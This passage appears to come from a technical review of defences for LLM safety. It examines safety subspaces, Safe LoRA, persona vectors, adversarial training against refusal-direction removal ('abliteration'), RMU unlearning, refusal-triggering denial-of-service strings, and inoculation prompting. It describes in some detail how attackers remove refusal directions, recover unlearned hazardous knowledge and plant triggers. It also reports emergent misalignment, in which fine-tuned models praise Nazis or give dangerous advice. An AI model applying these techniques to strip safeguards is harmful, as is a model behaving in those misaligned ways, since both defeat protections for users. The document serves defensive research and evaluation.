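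Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five open-weight models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and three Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version and applied singular value decomposition to the difference, which breaks a matrix into perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the matrix each accounts for. They then fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful examples, and projected the resulting weight updates onto the top-ranked directions.

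Their first measure is the energy-kept ratio:

energy kept = |PΔ|² / |Δ|²

P is the projection, and |·|² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. Harmful updates and mathematics updates kept about the same share of their energy in the safety directions, so the ratio cannot distinguish a harmful update from a useful one. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions, as it did for random directions. If harmful training worked mainly through the safety directions, a harmful update should have kept a larger share there than a mathematics update.

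The effects on behaviour were less even. The next table shows how much of fine-tuning's full effect remained when the researchers kept only the part of the update along half of the possible directions. The percentages are calculated from their average scores.

| Model | Mathematics gain kept, main directions | Mathematics gain kept, random directions | Added harmfulness kept, main directions | Added harmfulness kept, random directions |
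|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |

The main directions preserved more of both effects than random ones did, so Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the main directions reflect learning in general, not safety. But in four of the five models, the advantage over random directions was clearly larger for harmfulness than for mathematics, a difference they play down. This is only a hint that the main directions matter somewhat more for safety, because the mathematics percentages are rough. A change of 0.01 in accuracy moves some of them by 14 points.

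Ponkshe and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then removed the main directions from the update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Compared with removing random directions, this reduced mathematical ability more and harmfulness at about the same rate, so it would have been no better for a developer trying to remove only the harm from a mixed update.

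#### Measuring overlap between updates

The second measure compares two updates directly. It takes the main directions of each, enough to account for a chosen share of its energy, and computes

overlap = |AᵀB|² / min(k_A, k_B)

The columns of A and B are the k_A and k_B directions, each scaled to length 1. The result is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular and 1 if one set contains the other. Random sets in d dimensions have an average overlap of max(k_A, k_B)/d. With 100 and 200 directions in 4,096 dimensions, that average is 0.049, so an overlap of 0.05 would be no more than expected by chance, and one of 0.15 would be about three times the chance level.

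All the updates overlapped more than chance predicts. In the chat models, the largest overlap was between the mathematics update and the harmful one. If safety had its own directions, the largest should have been between harmful training and the training that had made the model safe, because both change safety. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the test on base models that they had trained only on safe answers, and there the mathematics update overlapped most with the safety update.

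Neither comparison is conclusive. In the first, some of the overlap may arise because the mathematics and harmful updates started from the same chat model and used similar short training, while the chat model itself came from a company's much longer training. The second comparison avoids part of this problem, but its safety training was too weak to be a good guide to where safety lies in the weights. That training lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54 on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas Meta's own chat version scored 1.74.

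Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap between the activations on harmful and mathematical prompts. This is compatible with a refusal direction. If all harmful prompts scored about 5 on some line and all harmless ones about −5, both groups would lie along the same line, so their overlap would be 1, yet the score would separate them perfectly. The researchers accept that steering along one direction can control refusal in a particular model, but they dispute that such a direction is specific to safety and survives further training.

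### Methods that restrict the update

Several defences nevertheless work by restricting weight updates. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, compute the difference V between a chat model's weights and its base model's, separately for each weight matrix. They then replace a LoRA update Δ with

Δ' = VVᵀΔ / |V|

but only where Δ and Δ' point in sufficiently different directions. |V| is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The method needs no extra data or training.

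| Fine-tuning data for Llama 2 7B | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, Safe LoRA | Usefulness, LoRA | Usefulness, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 out of 10 | 6.34 out of 10 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 out of 10 | 5.62 out of 10 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because discarding the update would have given the same result. Hsu and colleagues changed every LoRA matrix in this test, and the resulting model scored almost exactly the same as the original on both safety and usefulness.

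The formula can come close to doing that, because it shrinks an update as well as redirecting it. For example, if V had 0.2 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, VVᵀ/|V| would have about 0.18 and 0.045 on its diagonal. An update of (1, 1) would become (0.18, 0.045), which is 13% of its original length. A true projection would leave the update unchanged, because V's two directions span the whole plane.

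*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested whether a similar defence on Llama 3.1 8B works by shrinking the weight update. At one setting, the defence cut a harmful update to 8% of its size, and the model again refused at least 94% of harmful requests. Shrinking the update by the same amount without changing its direction worked equally well. The attackers in these tests had adapted their training to the defence. Against ordinary harmful fine-tuning, projecting onto random directions repaired much less, so the choice of directions may still matter there.

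Safe LoRA's result on the mixed dataset is the strongest challenge to Ponkshe and colleagues' conclusion that safety gains always bring a proportional loss of usefulness. Safe LoRA changed only 7 of the LoRA matrices, about 11%, yet it removed 86% of the rise in attack success and kept 95% of the gain in summarising. The two papers do not directly contradict each other, because Ponkshe and colleagues projected either all layers or one layer at a time and never selected the few whose updates deviated most from V. Summarising in a particular style may also survive such editing better than mathematics does. But the conclusion that Ponkshe and colleagues drew is too strong for what they tested. It would help to know how well simply shrinking the same seven matrices, or seven random ones, would work.

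Restricting updates works less well against deliberately harmful data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports tests of SaLoRA, which keeps updates perpendicular to features it identifies as safety-related. The refusal rate was 99% after harmless training, but when 5% of the data was harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 94% to 96% for plain LoRA. Repairs to updates may not last either. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) found that methods for removing backdoors from LoRA updates seemed to succeed, but brief retraining on five examples brought the backdoors back.

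These methods are worth trying when a developer's data is harmless, as is fine-tuning that protects refusal features found by a sparse autoencoder. Anyone who uses one should also test the plain update scaled to a half, a quarter and a tenth of its size. If a smaller update gives the same balance of safety and usefulness, the special directions add nothing.

### Following a trait along one direction

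A direction can be useful for monitoring a trait even if it is not unique to that trait. In *Persona Vectors*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took each model's average activations when it was instructed to show a trait and subtracted its average activations when it was instructed to avoid the trait. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations brought the trait out, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

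Models whose activations moved further along the same vector during fine-tuning showed more of the trait afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Movement along one trait's vector also correlated with other traits, at 0.34 to 0.86, so the vectors were not perfectly specific.

This gives the developer another check on the data before training. The researchers compared the training answers with the original model's answers to the same prompts, and measured how much further the training answers lay along the vector. A large gap predicted that training would strengthen the trait, and the measurement could flag individual examples as well as whole datasets. The method only finds traits for which someone has built a vector.

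Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to prevent the change. Subtracting a vector after training reduced the trait but could lower general-knowledge scores. Adding the vector during training largely prevented the unwanted traits and preserved general knowledge better. The added vector already produces the trait, so the weights change less to produce it, and the developer removes the vector when training ends. Inoculation prompting, which asks for the unwanted trait in the training prompts, relies on a similar idea.

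These results cover traits and general ability, not resistance to jailbreaks. Li and colleagues found that vectors for traits like sycophancy and hallucination can overlap with the refusal direction, so a model protected in this way needs testing with the same jailbreak attacks as any other fine-tuned model.

### What the developer can settle before training

Before training, the developer can rule out particular faults in the data:

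| Check on the data | What a good result rules out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Screen for harmful content | Openly harmful examples, as far as the screen detects them | Harmless examples that weaken refusal |
| Count how many requests the original model refuses | Large-scale training against existing refusals | Damage from ordinary data and harsh training settings |
| Compute CHES scores for preference pairs | Most pairs likely to lower the preferred answer's probability | Harm from other causes, such as wrong labels |
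| Measure the data along trait vectors | A strong push towards a trait with a reliable vector | Changes in traits without a vector |

Checking the data alone cannot show that the trained model will be safe. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same 100 Alpaca examples and found an attack success rate of 2.4% with one training method and 75.4% with another. A short trial run with the intended method and settings is therefore more informative than inspecting the data further. The model still has to be tested after the full run, because LoRA's protection weakened as the number of examples grew from 100 to 5,000.

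The developer should test saved copies of the model at several points during training, on both plain harmful requests and jailbreaks. If refusal has fallen, adding a few refusal examples may restore it. The developer should then repeat the jailbreak tests, because the 0% that Guo and colleagues reached after ten examples was for plain requests.

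## Measuring refusal again after adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while they train it, so that it learns to refuse despite the attack. This can make jailbreaks succeed less often, but it also changes how the model represents refusal, and the new representation may be as easy to remove as the old one, or easier. Developers should compute the trained model's refusal direction, remove it, and count how many harmful requests the model still refuses. Attackers need the model's weights to remove a direction, so this check matters most for open-weight models.

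### Attacking the model during training

All forms of adversarial training try to limit the worst damage that a small disturbance can do:

minimise over θ: average over requests of [ the largest loss(θ, δ) with |δ| ≤ ε ]

Here θ is the model's weights, δ is the disturbance, ε limits the size of δ, and the loss is high when the model answers badly. The forms differ in where they apply δ.

An attack on the input changes the wording of the prompt. This is the most realistic kind of attack, but it is slow because the search has to try many wordings. Yu and colleagues report that one such method runs the model 2,566 times for every run in ordinary refusal training. An attack on the embeddings changes the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the first layer. Latent adversarial training changes the activations in a later layer, where the model represents more abstract properties of the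 text. An algorithm can adjust embeddings and activations gradually towards the worst case, so both methods need only about 11 times as many runs as ordinary training.

A model could learn to withstand these disturbances in two ways. It could develop backup signals for refusal, so that if one is lost, the others remain. Or it could make the difference between harmful and harmless requests so large and consistent that no permitted disturbance hides it. But attackers estimate the refusal direction from that same difference, so making it larger and more consistent gives them a better estimate.

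### How concentrated refusal is

Abbas and colleagues used singular value decomposition (SVD) to measure how far latent adversarial training had concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B. They paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones and subtracted the activations in each pair. SVD ranks perpendicular directions, or components, by how much of these differences they account for. Component i has a singular value sᵢ, and its share of the differences is

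share = sᵢ² / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose two pairs have the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their squared lengths add up to 34, of which 32 lies along the first axis, so the first component's share is 94%. The average difference is (4, 0), and projecting out that direction removes the same 94%. If the differences are instead (1, 4) and (1, −4), the first component's share is still 94%, but the average difference is (1, 0), and projecting out that direction removes only 6%. A high share therefore matters for this attack only if the first component points nearly the same way as the refusal direction.

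A developer should not subtract the average difference from the data before applying SVD, because that would remove the refusal direction from the measurement. Abbas and colleagues call their shares "explained variance", which usually implies this subtraction, but they don't say whether they did it.

The first two components had shares of 49% and 5% in the original model, about 54% together, and 44% and 5% after embedding training. After latent adversarial training, they had 54% and 20%, about 74% together. Refusal was more concentrated, but most of the increase was in the second component, which an attack on a single direction may leave in place. Removing both components would have been a better test of whether the concentration made the model more vulnerable.

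### Removing the direction

Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model at layer 14, removed it at every layer, and sent the model 520 harmful requests. They also tried directions taken from other versions of the model. The table shows how often each model still refused.

| Model attacked | Its own direction removed | Original model's direction removed | Latent-trained model's direction removed |
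|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| After embedding training | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| After latent adversarial training | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The paper's claim that latent adversarial training made the model more vulnerable rests on a refusal rate of 16.9% against 20.4%, or 88 refusals against 106. The confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, which doesn't rule out a significant difference. But if the two models were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large would arise about 15% of the time. The 95% interval for the change in refusal rate runs from a fall of 8.2 points to a rise of 1.3. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take about 2,000 requests per model, or fewer if the models were compared request by request.

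The result for embedding training is much clearer. With its own direction removed, that model refused 17.7 points more often than the original (interval 12.3 to 23.1). But these intervals account only for variation in the choice of requests. Abbas and colleagues tested one trained model per method, and training runs can differ a great deal. In *INSEP*, a comparison of seven defences, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that some runs of latent adversarial training produced models that refused almost everything.

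Concentration also predicts the size of the effect poorly. Compared with the original model, latent adversarial training raised the share of the first two components by 20 points and lowered refusal by only 3.5 points. Embedding training lowered that share by less than 6 points but raised refusal by nearly 18.

### Using a direction from another model

When Abbas and colleagues removed the same direction from both models, the latent-trained model refused more often than the original. Removing the original's direction left refusal rates of 25.8% in the latent-trained model and 20.4% in the original. Removing the latent-trained model's direction left rates of 16.9% and 10.8%. Latent adversarial training seems to have made refusal slightly harder to remove and to have given attackers a more effective direction to remove. These two effects roughly cancel out for an attacker who uses the model's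 own direction.

The harm was clearest in the original model, whose refusal rate fell from 20.4% to 10.8% when the attack used the latent-trained model's direction instead of the original model's own. A developer who releases a defended version of a model that is already public may therefore make the older version easier to attack, and should test the new direction on both versions.

Embedding training looks less effective in this comparison. An attacker who took the direction from the original Llama 2, which anyone can download, would reduce the embedding-trained model's refusal rate to 24.0%, not significantly above the original's 20.4%. The training seems to have made the direction harder to estimate while leaving refusal almost as dependent on it.

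### Training with the refusal feature removed

Yu and colleagues built a defence around the attack itself. Their method, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), removes the refusal direction from the model's activations on some of the harmful requests during training and still trains the model to refuse them. With p as the probability of removing the direction, the loss is

p × (refusal loss with the direction removed) + (1 − p) × (ordinary refusal loss) + (loss on helpful answers to harmless requests)

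The refusal direction changes as the model learns, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT doesn't have to search for an adversarial perturbation, so it needs only about 50% more forward passes than ordinary refusal training.

The next table gives their attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, under removal of the direction and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Training | Refusal direction removed | Optimised suffixes | PAIR |
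|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.3% | 27.1% | 29.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 50.8% | 28.3% | 29.1% |
| Embedding training | 36.5% | 11.8% | 16.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 45.0% | 9.1% | 20.7% |
| ReFAT | 10.4% | 13.3% | 11.5% |

Latent adversarial training did not make this model more vulnerable to having the direction removed. Yu and colleagues used a released model trained with a later form of the method, which aims the disturbances at particular harmful behaviours, so their result doesn't contradict that of Abbas and colleagues. In the table, latent adversarial training cut the success of optimised suffixes by two thirds but made removing the direction only slightly less successful. It could therefore be a good choice for a model that people can reach only through prompts, but a weak one for an open-weight model.

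ReFAT did much better against removal of the refusal direction, as expected, since its training simulates this attack. Some suffixes still worked, especially those that made the model answer in another language or in slang. Yu and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions.

### Why later tests disagree

Two later studies give very different results for the same defences. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) removed a separate direction at each layer of Llama 3 8B. This attack succeeded on 85.1% of harmful requests in the original model, 6.8% after latent adversarial training and 4.4% after ReFAT. These low rates may overstate how well the defences work, because a model also gets a low score if it refuses everything or if the attack leaves it unable to answer coherently.

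Even without an attack, the model trained with latent adversarial training fully answered only 20.8% of harmless requests that sound alarming. Yu and colleagues had measured 98% on a similar test, so the two groups may have used different versions of the model. When Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the ReFAT model, its conversation quality fell from 7.4 to 2.5 out of 10. This damage gave some protection, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker, but they overcame it with Heretic, a public tool that searches automatically for the best way to edit the weights. After 200 trials, Heretic reached an attack success rate of 82.3% against latent adversarial training and 85.3% against ReFAT, close to the 88.7% for the undefended model.

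Brugere and colleagues retrained eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with the defences, then removed the refusal direction and scored the harm in the models' answers from 0 to 1. The average was 0.46 for the original models, 0.44 after latent adversarial training and 0.64 after ReFAT, so ReFAT had apparently made the models easier to attack. But when Muhamed and colleagues retrained five other models with ReFAT, removing the direction succeeded less often in all five, though in Mistral 7B the success rate fell only from 86.3% to 57.6%. The settings may therefore matter as much as the method. Each group was also comparing these defences with one of its own.

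### Hiding refusal or spreading it out

Other defences try to stop attackers from finding the refusal direction, or to make removing it less useful. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reviews several, including extended refusal, which trains a model to spread refusal over many token positions. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), models with this training still refused more than 90% of harmful requests after the refusal direction was removed, while refusal in the original models fell by 70 to 80 percentage points. ("Abliteration" is the popular name for editing the refusal direction out of the weights.) The attack also made the defended models less capable and less coherent, which suggests that refusal had become entangled with their other abilities. According to Brugere and colleagues' survey, the original evaluation tested only attacks that remove the direction.

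Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, hides the direction instead. The method edits the weights so that layers write refusal along a random vector, or alias. In the simplest case, a layer's output y becomes

y' = y + (a − r)(r·y)

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and a is the alias. If r = (1, 0) and a = (0, 0.1), the output (3, 4) becomes (0, 4.3). The refusal signal has moved from the first axis to the second and become much smaller. Truong then adjusts the later layers to respond to the alias as they would have responded to r.

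The defence raised the refusal score after removal (higher means more refusal) from 5.7 to 7.8 in Llama 3 8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 in Gemma 2 9B. The Llama result is weak evidence, because the attack had lowered the undefended model's score only from 10.0 to 5.7. In Gemma, the defence reduced accuracy on school mathematics from 56% to 34%. Truong tested only one attack and warns that the method is useless if attackers already have the original weights. It therefore cannot protect a new version of a public model.

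Muhamed and colleagues' own defence changes a few neurons so that harmful requests produce a decoy, a large signal perpendicular to the refusal direction. An attacker who estimates the refusal direction by subtracting average activations then gets one that points mostly at the decoy. This reduced the success rate of ordinary removal in Llama 3 8B from 85.1% to 1.8%, and Heretic reached only 18%. But an attacker can remove one direction, estimate another from the altered model, and repeat. Over eight rounds, this succeeded on up to 65% of requests against a version with several decoys, and on 58% to 75% against the three trained defences in the same test.

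Using more decoys has a cost. If their total strength is B and the developer divides it equally among k independent directions, each has a strength of only

B / √k

so four decoys are each half as strong as one. In Llama 3 8B, going from one decoy to four raised the success of removing a single direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered the success of removing 16 directions from 5% to 2%. Muhamed and colleagues did not test attackers who fine-tune the model or who have the original weights.

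Brugere and colleagues' defence, INSEP, trains the model until harmful and harmless requests look alike along the direction that an attacker would estimate. In Llama 3.2 1B, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one along this direction 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% after, which is no better than chance. Another linear classifier could still separate the requests almost perfectly, but removing its direction did not stop the model from refusing. Across the eight models, the average harm score after ordinary removal fell from 0.46 to 0.08.

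INSEP did less well when attackers could choose among the last five token positions, with a worst-case harm score of 0.33 in Llama 3.2 1B. Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who optimise a new direction on the defended model, which is how Wollschläger and colleagues found additional refusal directions.

None of the seven defences compared stopped an attacker who retrained the model. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3.2 1B had a harm score of 0.73 without a defence and between 0.71 and 0.79 with one. The comparison did not include extended refusal or the decoys.

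### Running the check

The developer should estimate the refusal direction again from the trained model, trying several layers and token positions. SVD can show how concentrated the activation differences between harmful and harmless prompts have become, and whether more than one direction is worth removing. The developer should then compare refusal rates after removing the trained model's direction, the original model's direction, or the first few SVD components together. If the original weights are public, the developer should use the lowest of these rates to judge the model's robustness.

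A low attack success rate may come from nonsense or blanket refusal, so the developer should read some of the attacked model's answers and test the model on harmless requests. An automated search such as Heretic is also worth running, since it takes only 30 to 60 minutes on one A100 GPU and exposed weaknesses that a fixed attack missed. If the defence involves training, the developer should repeat the test on at least three separately trained models.

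A developer releasing a model's weights should add a short fine-tuning attack. If users can only prompt the model, the developer should run jailbreak tests first, and this check mainly shows what would happen if the weights leaked.

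## Checking whether a fix gives attackers a new trigger

An attacker needs the model's weights to remove a refusal direction, but anyone who can prompt the model can use words that a fix has turned into a trigger. Researchers have found such triggers after unlearning and after inoculation prompting. Attackers can also trigger refusal on purpose to stop a model from doing legitimate work.

A working trigger proves only that the fix and the attack share an input. They rely on the same internal feature only if the input works by changing the same activations that the fix changes.

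### Unlearning that reacts to a single word

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains a model so that text on a dangerous topic produces a meaningless activation. The training minimises

loss = average over dangerous text of |h − cu|² + α × average over ordinary text of |h − h₀|²

Here h is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀ is the original model's activation on the same text, and u is a random vector of length 1. The number c sets the length of the target, and α sets how strongly training preserves the original activations on ordinary text. After training, later layers receive nearly the same activation for every dangerous question, so the model gives a wrong or nonsensical answer.

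The usual test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) applied RMU to Zephyr 7B, an open-weight model. The model's average accuracy on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell only from 58.4% to 56.8%.

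The researchers then replaced one wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the unlearned material but was unrelated to the question. They tested several other unlearning methods in the same way. Adaptive RMU adjusts the length of the random target to suit each text. NPO trains the model against the dangerous answers, and DPO trains it to prefer "I don't know". For NPO and DPO, the table shows the accuracy of the version of each method that the term affected most.

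| Model | Ordinary questions | With the forgotten term | With the term, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | Not applicable |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

The original model did slightly better with the term among the answer options, probably because it was obviously wrong. The RMU model lost 9.5 points, and the DPO model did no better than guessing. A user may cause this by accident by mentioning the virus in an innocent question. Someone who can insert the term into a document the model will read could also use it to make the answers worse.

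Dang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor because both train the model to react to particular inputs. RMU links the words in dangerous text with a random activation, and the loss does not separate the words that make the text dangerous from the rest. The second term of the loss should correct this by protecting ordinary text, but it can only protect words that appear in that text. In this experiment, the ordinary text came from a Wikipedia dataset published in 2016, several years before the virus was named, so it did not contain the name.

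Their repair adds fresh random noise to h₀ during training to make the model less sensitive to small shifts in its activations. For RMU, it restored 5 of the 12.5 points that separated the unlearned model from the original on questions containing the term. It worked much better for adaptive RMU, but recovered only 3 to 6 points in the other versions of NPO and DPO. The paper's theoretical guarantee is weak support because it concerns the probability that the noise completely cancels the term's effect, which can never exceed one half under the paper's formula.

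A good score on this test can also mean the unlearning failed. When the researchers tried dropout, a standard training technique that switches off random inputs, one NPO model scored 58.7% on the questions with the term but also 51.9% on WMDP, so it had forgotten almost nothing. The noise repair avoided this problem, raising the RMU model's WMDP score only from 28.2% to 29.8%. However, the repaired models relearned the hazardous material faster when the researchers fine-tuned them on it. The repair therefore suits a model behind an interface better than one with public weights.

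### Attacks that RMU resists and attacks that undo it

RMU makes some attacks harder. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why it resists GCG, an attack that optimises a suffix by estimating which token swaps would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. In an RMU model, the activation on a dangerous question stays close to cu whichever token the attacker swaps, so the estimates are near zero and don't help GCG choose between swaps. This explanation is mainly a mathematical argument, supported by an earlier demonstration from RMU's developers.

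An attack designed for RMU overcame most of its protection. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) optimised text to go before the question, instead of after it, so that the model would not detect the topic. Using only six questions for the search, they raised an RMU model's accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 29.9% to 53.9%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. RMU did better against a simpler attack that reads answers from the model's intermediate layers, which reached 31.8% accuracy with RMU and 48.2% with a model that had been trained with DPO to refuse the same questions.

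In the most informative attack, Łucki and colleagues removed directions from the unlearned model's activations. To find these directions, they ran the original and unlearned models on the hazardous material and subtracted one's average activation from the other's at each layer. Removing them raised the unlearned model's accuracy to 64.7%, a full recovery, and left its MMLU score at 57.3%. Removing the same direction at every layer gave 54.2%. The knowledge must still have been in the weights, because the attack changed only activations. The attack was less effective against NPO and DPO, where accuracy recovered to 45.1% and 50.7%.

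Fine-tuning can reverse unlearning almost as completely, even with data that contains none of the forgotten material. Ten examples from the set of text that the model was supposed to retain brought the RMU model back to 61.6%. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation. They ranked the components of the activations on the forgotten material by variance. Unlearning mostly changed the components with the most variation, and relearning reversed those changes first. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive

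share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−kσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along a component, T is the number of relearning steps, and k is a constant. If kσ²T has reached 3 for one component, relearning has reversed 95% of the change there. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, it has reversed only 3%.

This suggests confining unlearning to the minor components. Xiao and colleagues tested the idea by retraining unlearned models on 80% of the forgotten material and measuring accuracy on the other 20%, chosen to share as little information as possible with the rest. On cybersecurity questions, retraining raised the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B model unlearned with ordinary RMU from 28.7% to 54.6%, compared with 57.6% for the original model. With RMU's loss restricted to minor components, accuracy still reached 53.9%. Adding an existing method that filters the weight updates in a similar way limited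 it to 43.3%.

Removing a few directions undoes the fix, which is strong evidence that RMU and white-box attacks depend on the same internal feature. The evidence that the inserted word also depends on it is weaker. Dang and colleagues found that a larger c made RMU models do worse when the forgotten term was present, which suggests that the random target is involved. But if the term pulled activations towards that target, the shifts should mostly point the same way, and they were scattered around zero along the two components the researchers plotted.

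A developer can test this because they know u. They can measure u·h on ordinary questions with and without the term, then remove h's component along u and see whether accuracy returns. If it does, the term and the unlearning work through the same feature.

### Refusal as a way to deny service

An attacker can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. Suppose a model refuses any request with a harmfulness score above 0. A harmless request scores −4, and text inserted by an attacker adds 3, so the score is −1 and the model still answers. A fix that raises every score by 2 puts the plain request at −2 and the request with the inserted text at 1, so the fixed model answers the first and refuses the second. Testing the fix only on plain harmless requests would miss this.

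Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) gave an early demonstration in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*. They assumed that the attacker could alter the template that a user's software wraps around each request, for example by exploiting a software flaw or persuading the user to download a malicious template. Most of their targets were versions of Llama Guard, which screens requests for another model. The attack started with an openly harmful prompt, then repeatedly swapped and deleted tokens to make it shorter and less recognisable while ensuring that the guard still flagged it.

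With access to the weights of Llama Guard 3, researchers found strings of about 30 characters, made only of English words, that blocked over 97% of harmless requests. Without that access, they could still block about 85% by placing the text at the start or end of the request. The attack worked best on short requests and less well when the text appeared at a random position. Llama Guard 3 was easier to attack than the first version, particularly with text at random positions, where the success rate rose from 53.5% to 83.5%. The two versions are built on different models, so this does not prove that stronger safety training caused the increase.

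The attack was less effective against general-purpose chat models. It made GPT-3.5 refuse up to 52.7% of harmless requests and GPT-4o up to 15.5%. Strings found on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7%. The paper suggests that reasoning protected GPT-4o, but that model does not normally write a chain of thought before answering. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products.

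The more lasting concern is the effect such text could have on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. An agent that reads web pages, emails or files takes in text from many strangers, so an attacker may not need to tamper with the user's software. One refusal partway through a long task could also waste all the earlier work.

Fine-tuning can add a more convenient trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 20 examples to refuse whenever a bland instruction appeared in the prompt. It then refused 77.8% of harmless requests containing that instruction, while GPT-4o refused only 12.5%. A developer could accidentally create the same problem if the refusal examples in a training set share a template that the normal answers lack.

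These experiments give much stronger evidence of a shared input than of a shared internal feature. The attack searched for text that made the guard output "unsafe" or the chat model apologise, and the researchers did not measure activations. An inserted string might work by pushing activations along the refusal or harmfulness direction, and a developer can measure whether it does. Removing the refusal direction would be a weaker test, because it could stop the refusals even if the string had caused them in some other way.

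### Inoculation prompting

A model may learn a bad habit along with a useful skill if its training data contains both. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by adding a prompt that asks for the bad habit during training, then leaving it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned both traits. When every training example included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English without the instruction.

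The method's main safety use is preventing emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Tan and colleagues largely prevented this with a single training prompt that described the assistant as malicious. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation had a similar effect in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, reducing misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%.

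They suggest that the prompt makes the bad answers less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. But the model may also learn to show the trait when the prompt is present, which would make the prompt a trigger. Tan and colleagues found that other prompts could bring misalignment back too, including one that told a model trained on insecure code that it wrote secure code.

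#### When the trait returns

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this more systematically in *Conditional misalignment*. Across three datasets, inoculation prevented misalignment on standard tests, but the misalignment returned under the original prompt, under harmless prompts of a similar form, and even under prompts with the opposite meaning. The problem was less severe but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Those conditions are closer to how Anthropic has used inoculation to train its production models, so the worst figures from small experiments may overstate the risk in those models.

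The same thing can happen without an inoculation prompt. Developers may try to dilute bad training data with good data, and Dubiński and colleagues tested this by mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When 20% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer inside a code template. Further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples did not fully remove this kind of trigger from models trained only on insecure code.

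An attacker does not always need to control the system prompt. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked what to do if bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about a fishing trip instead.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved inoculation to an earlier stage of training and used an invented token as the cue. Prompts containing the token raised misalignment only after the model had also been fine-tuned on risky advice. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with an English synonym often still brought the misalignment back, but the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. A developer who tests one run with one wording could easily miss the problem.

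#### Evidence from the activations

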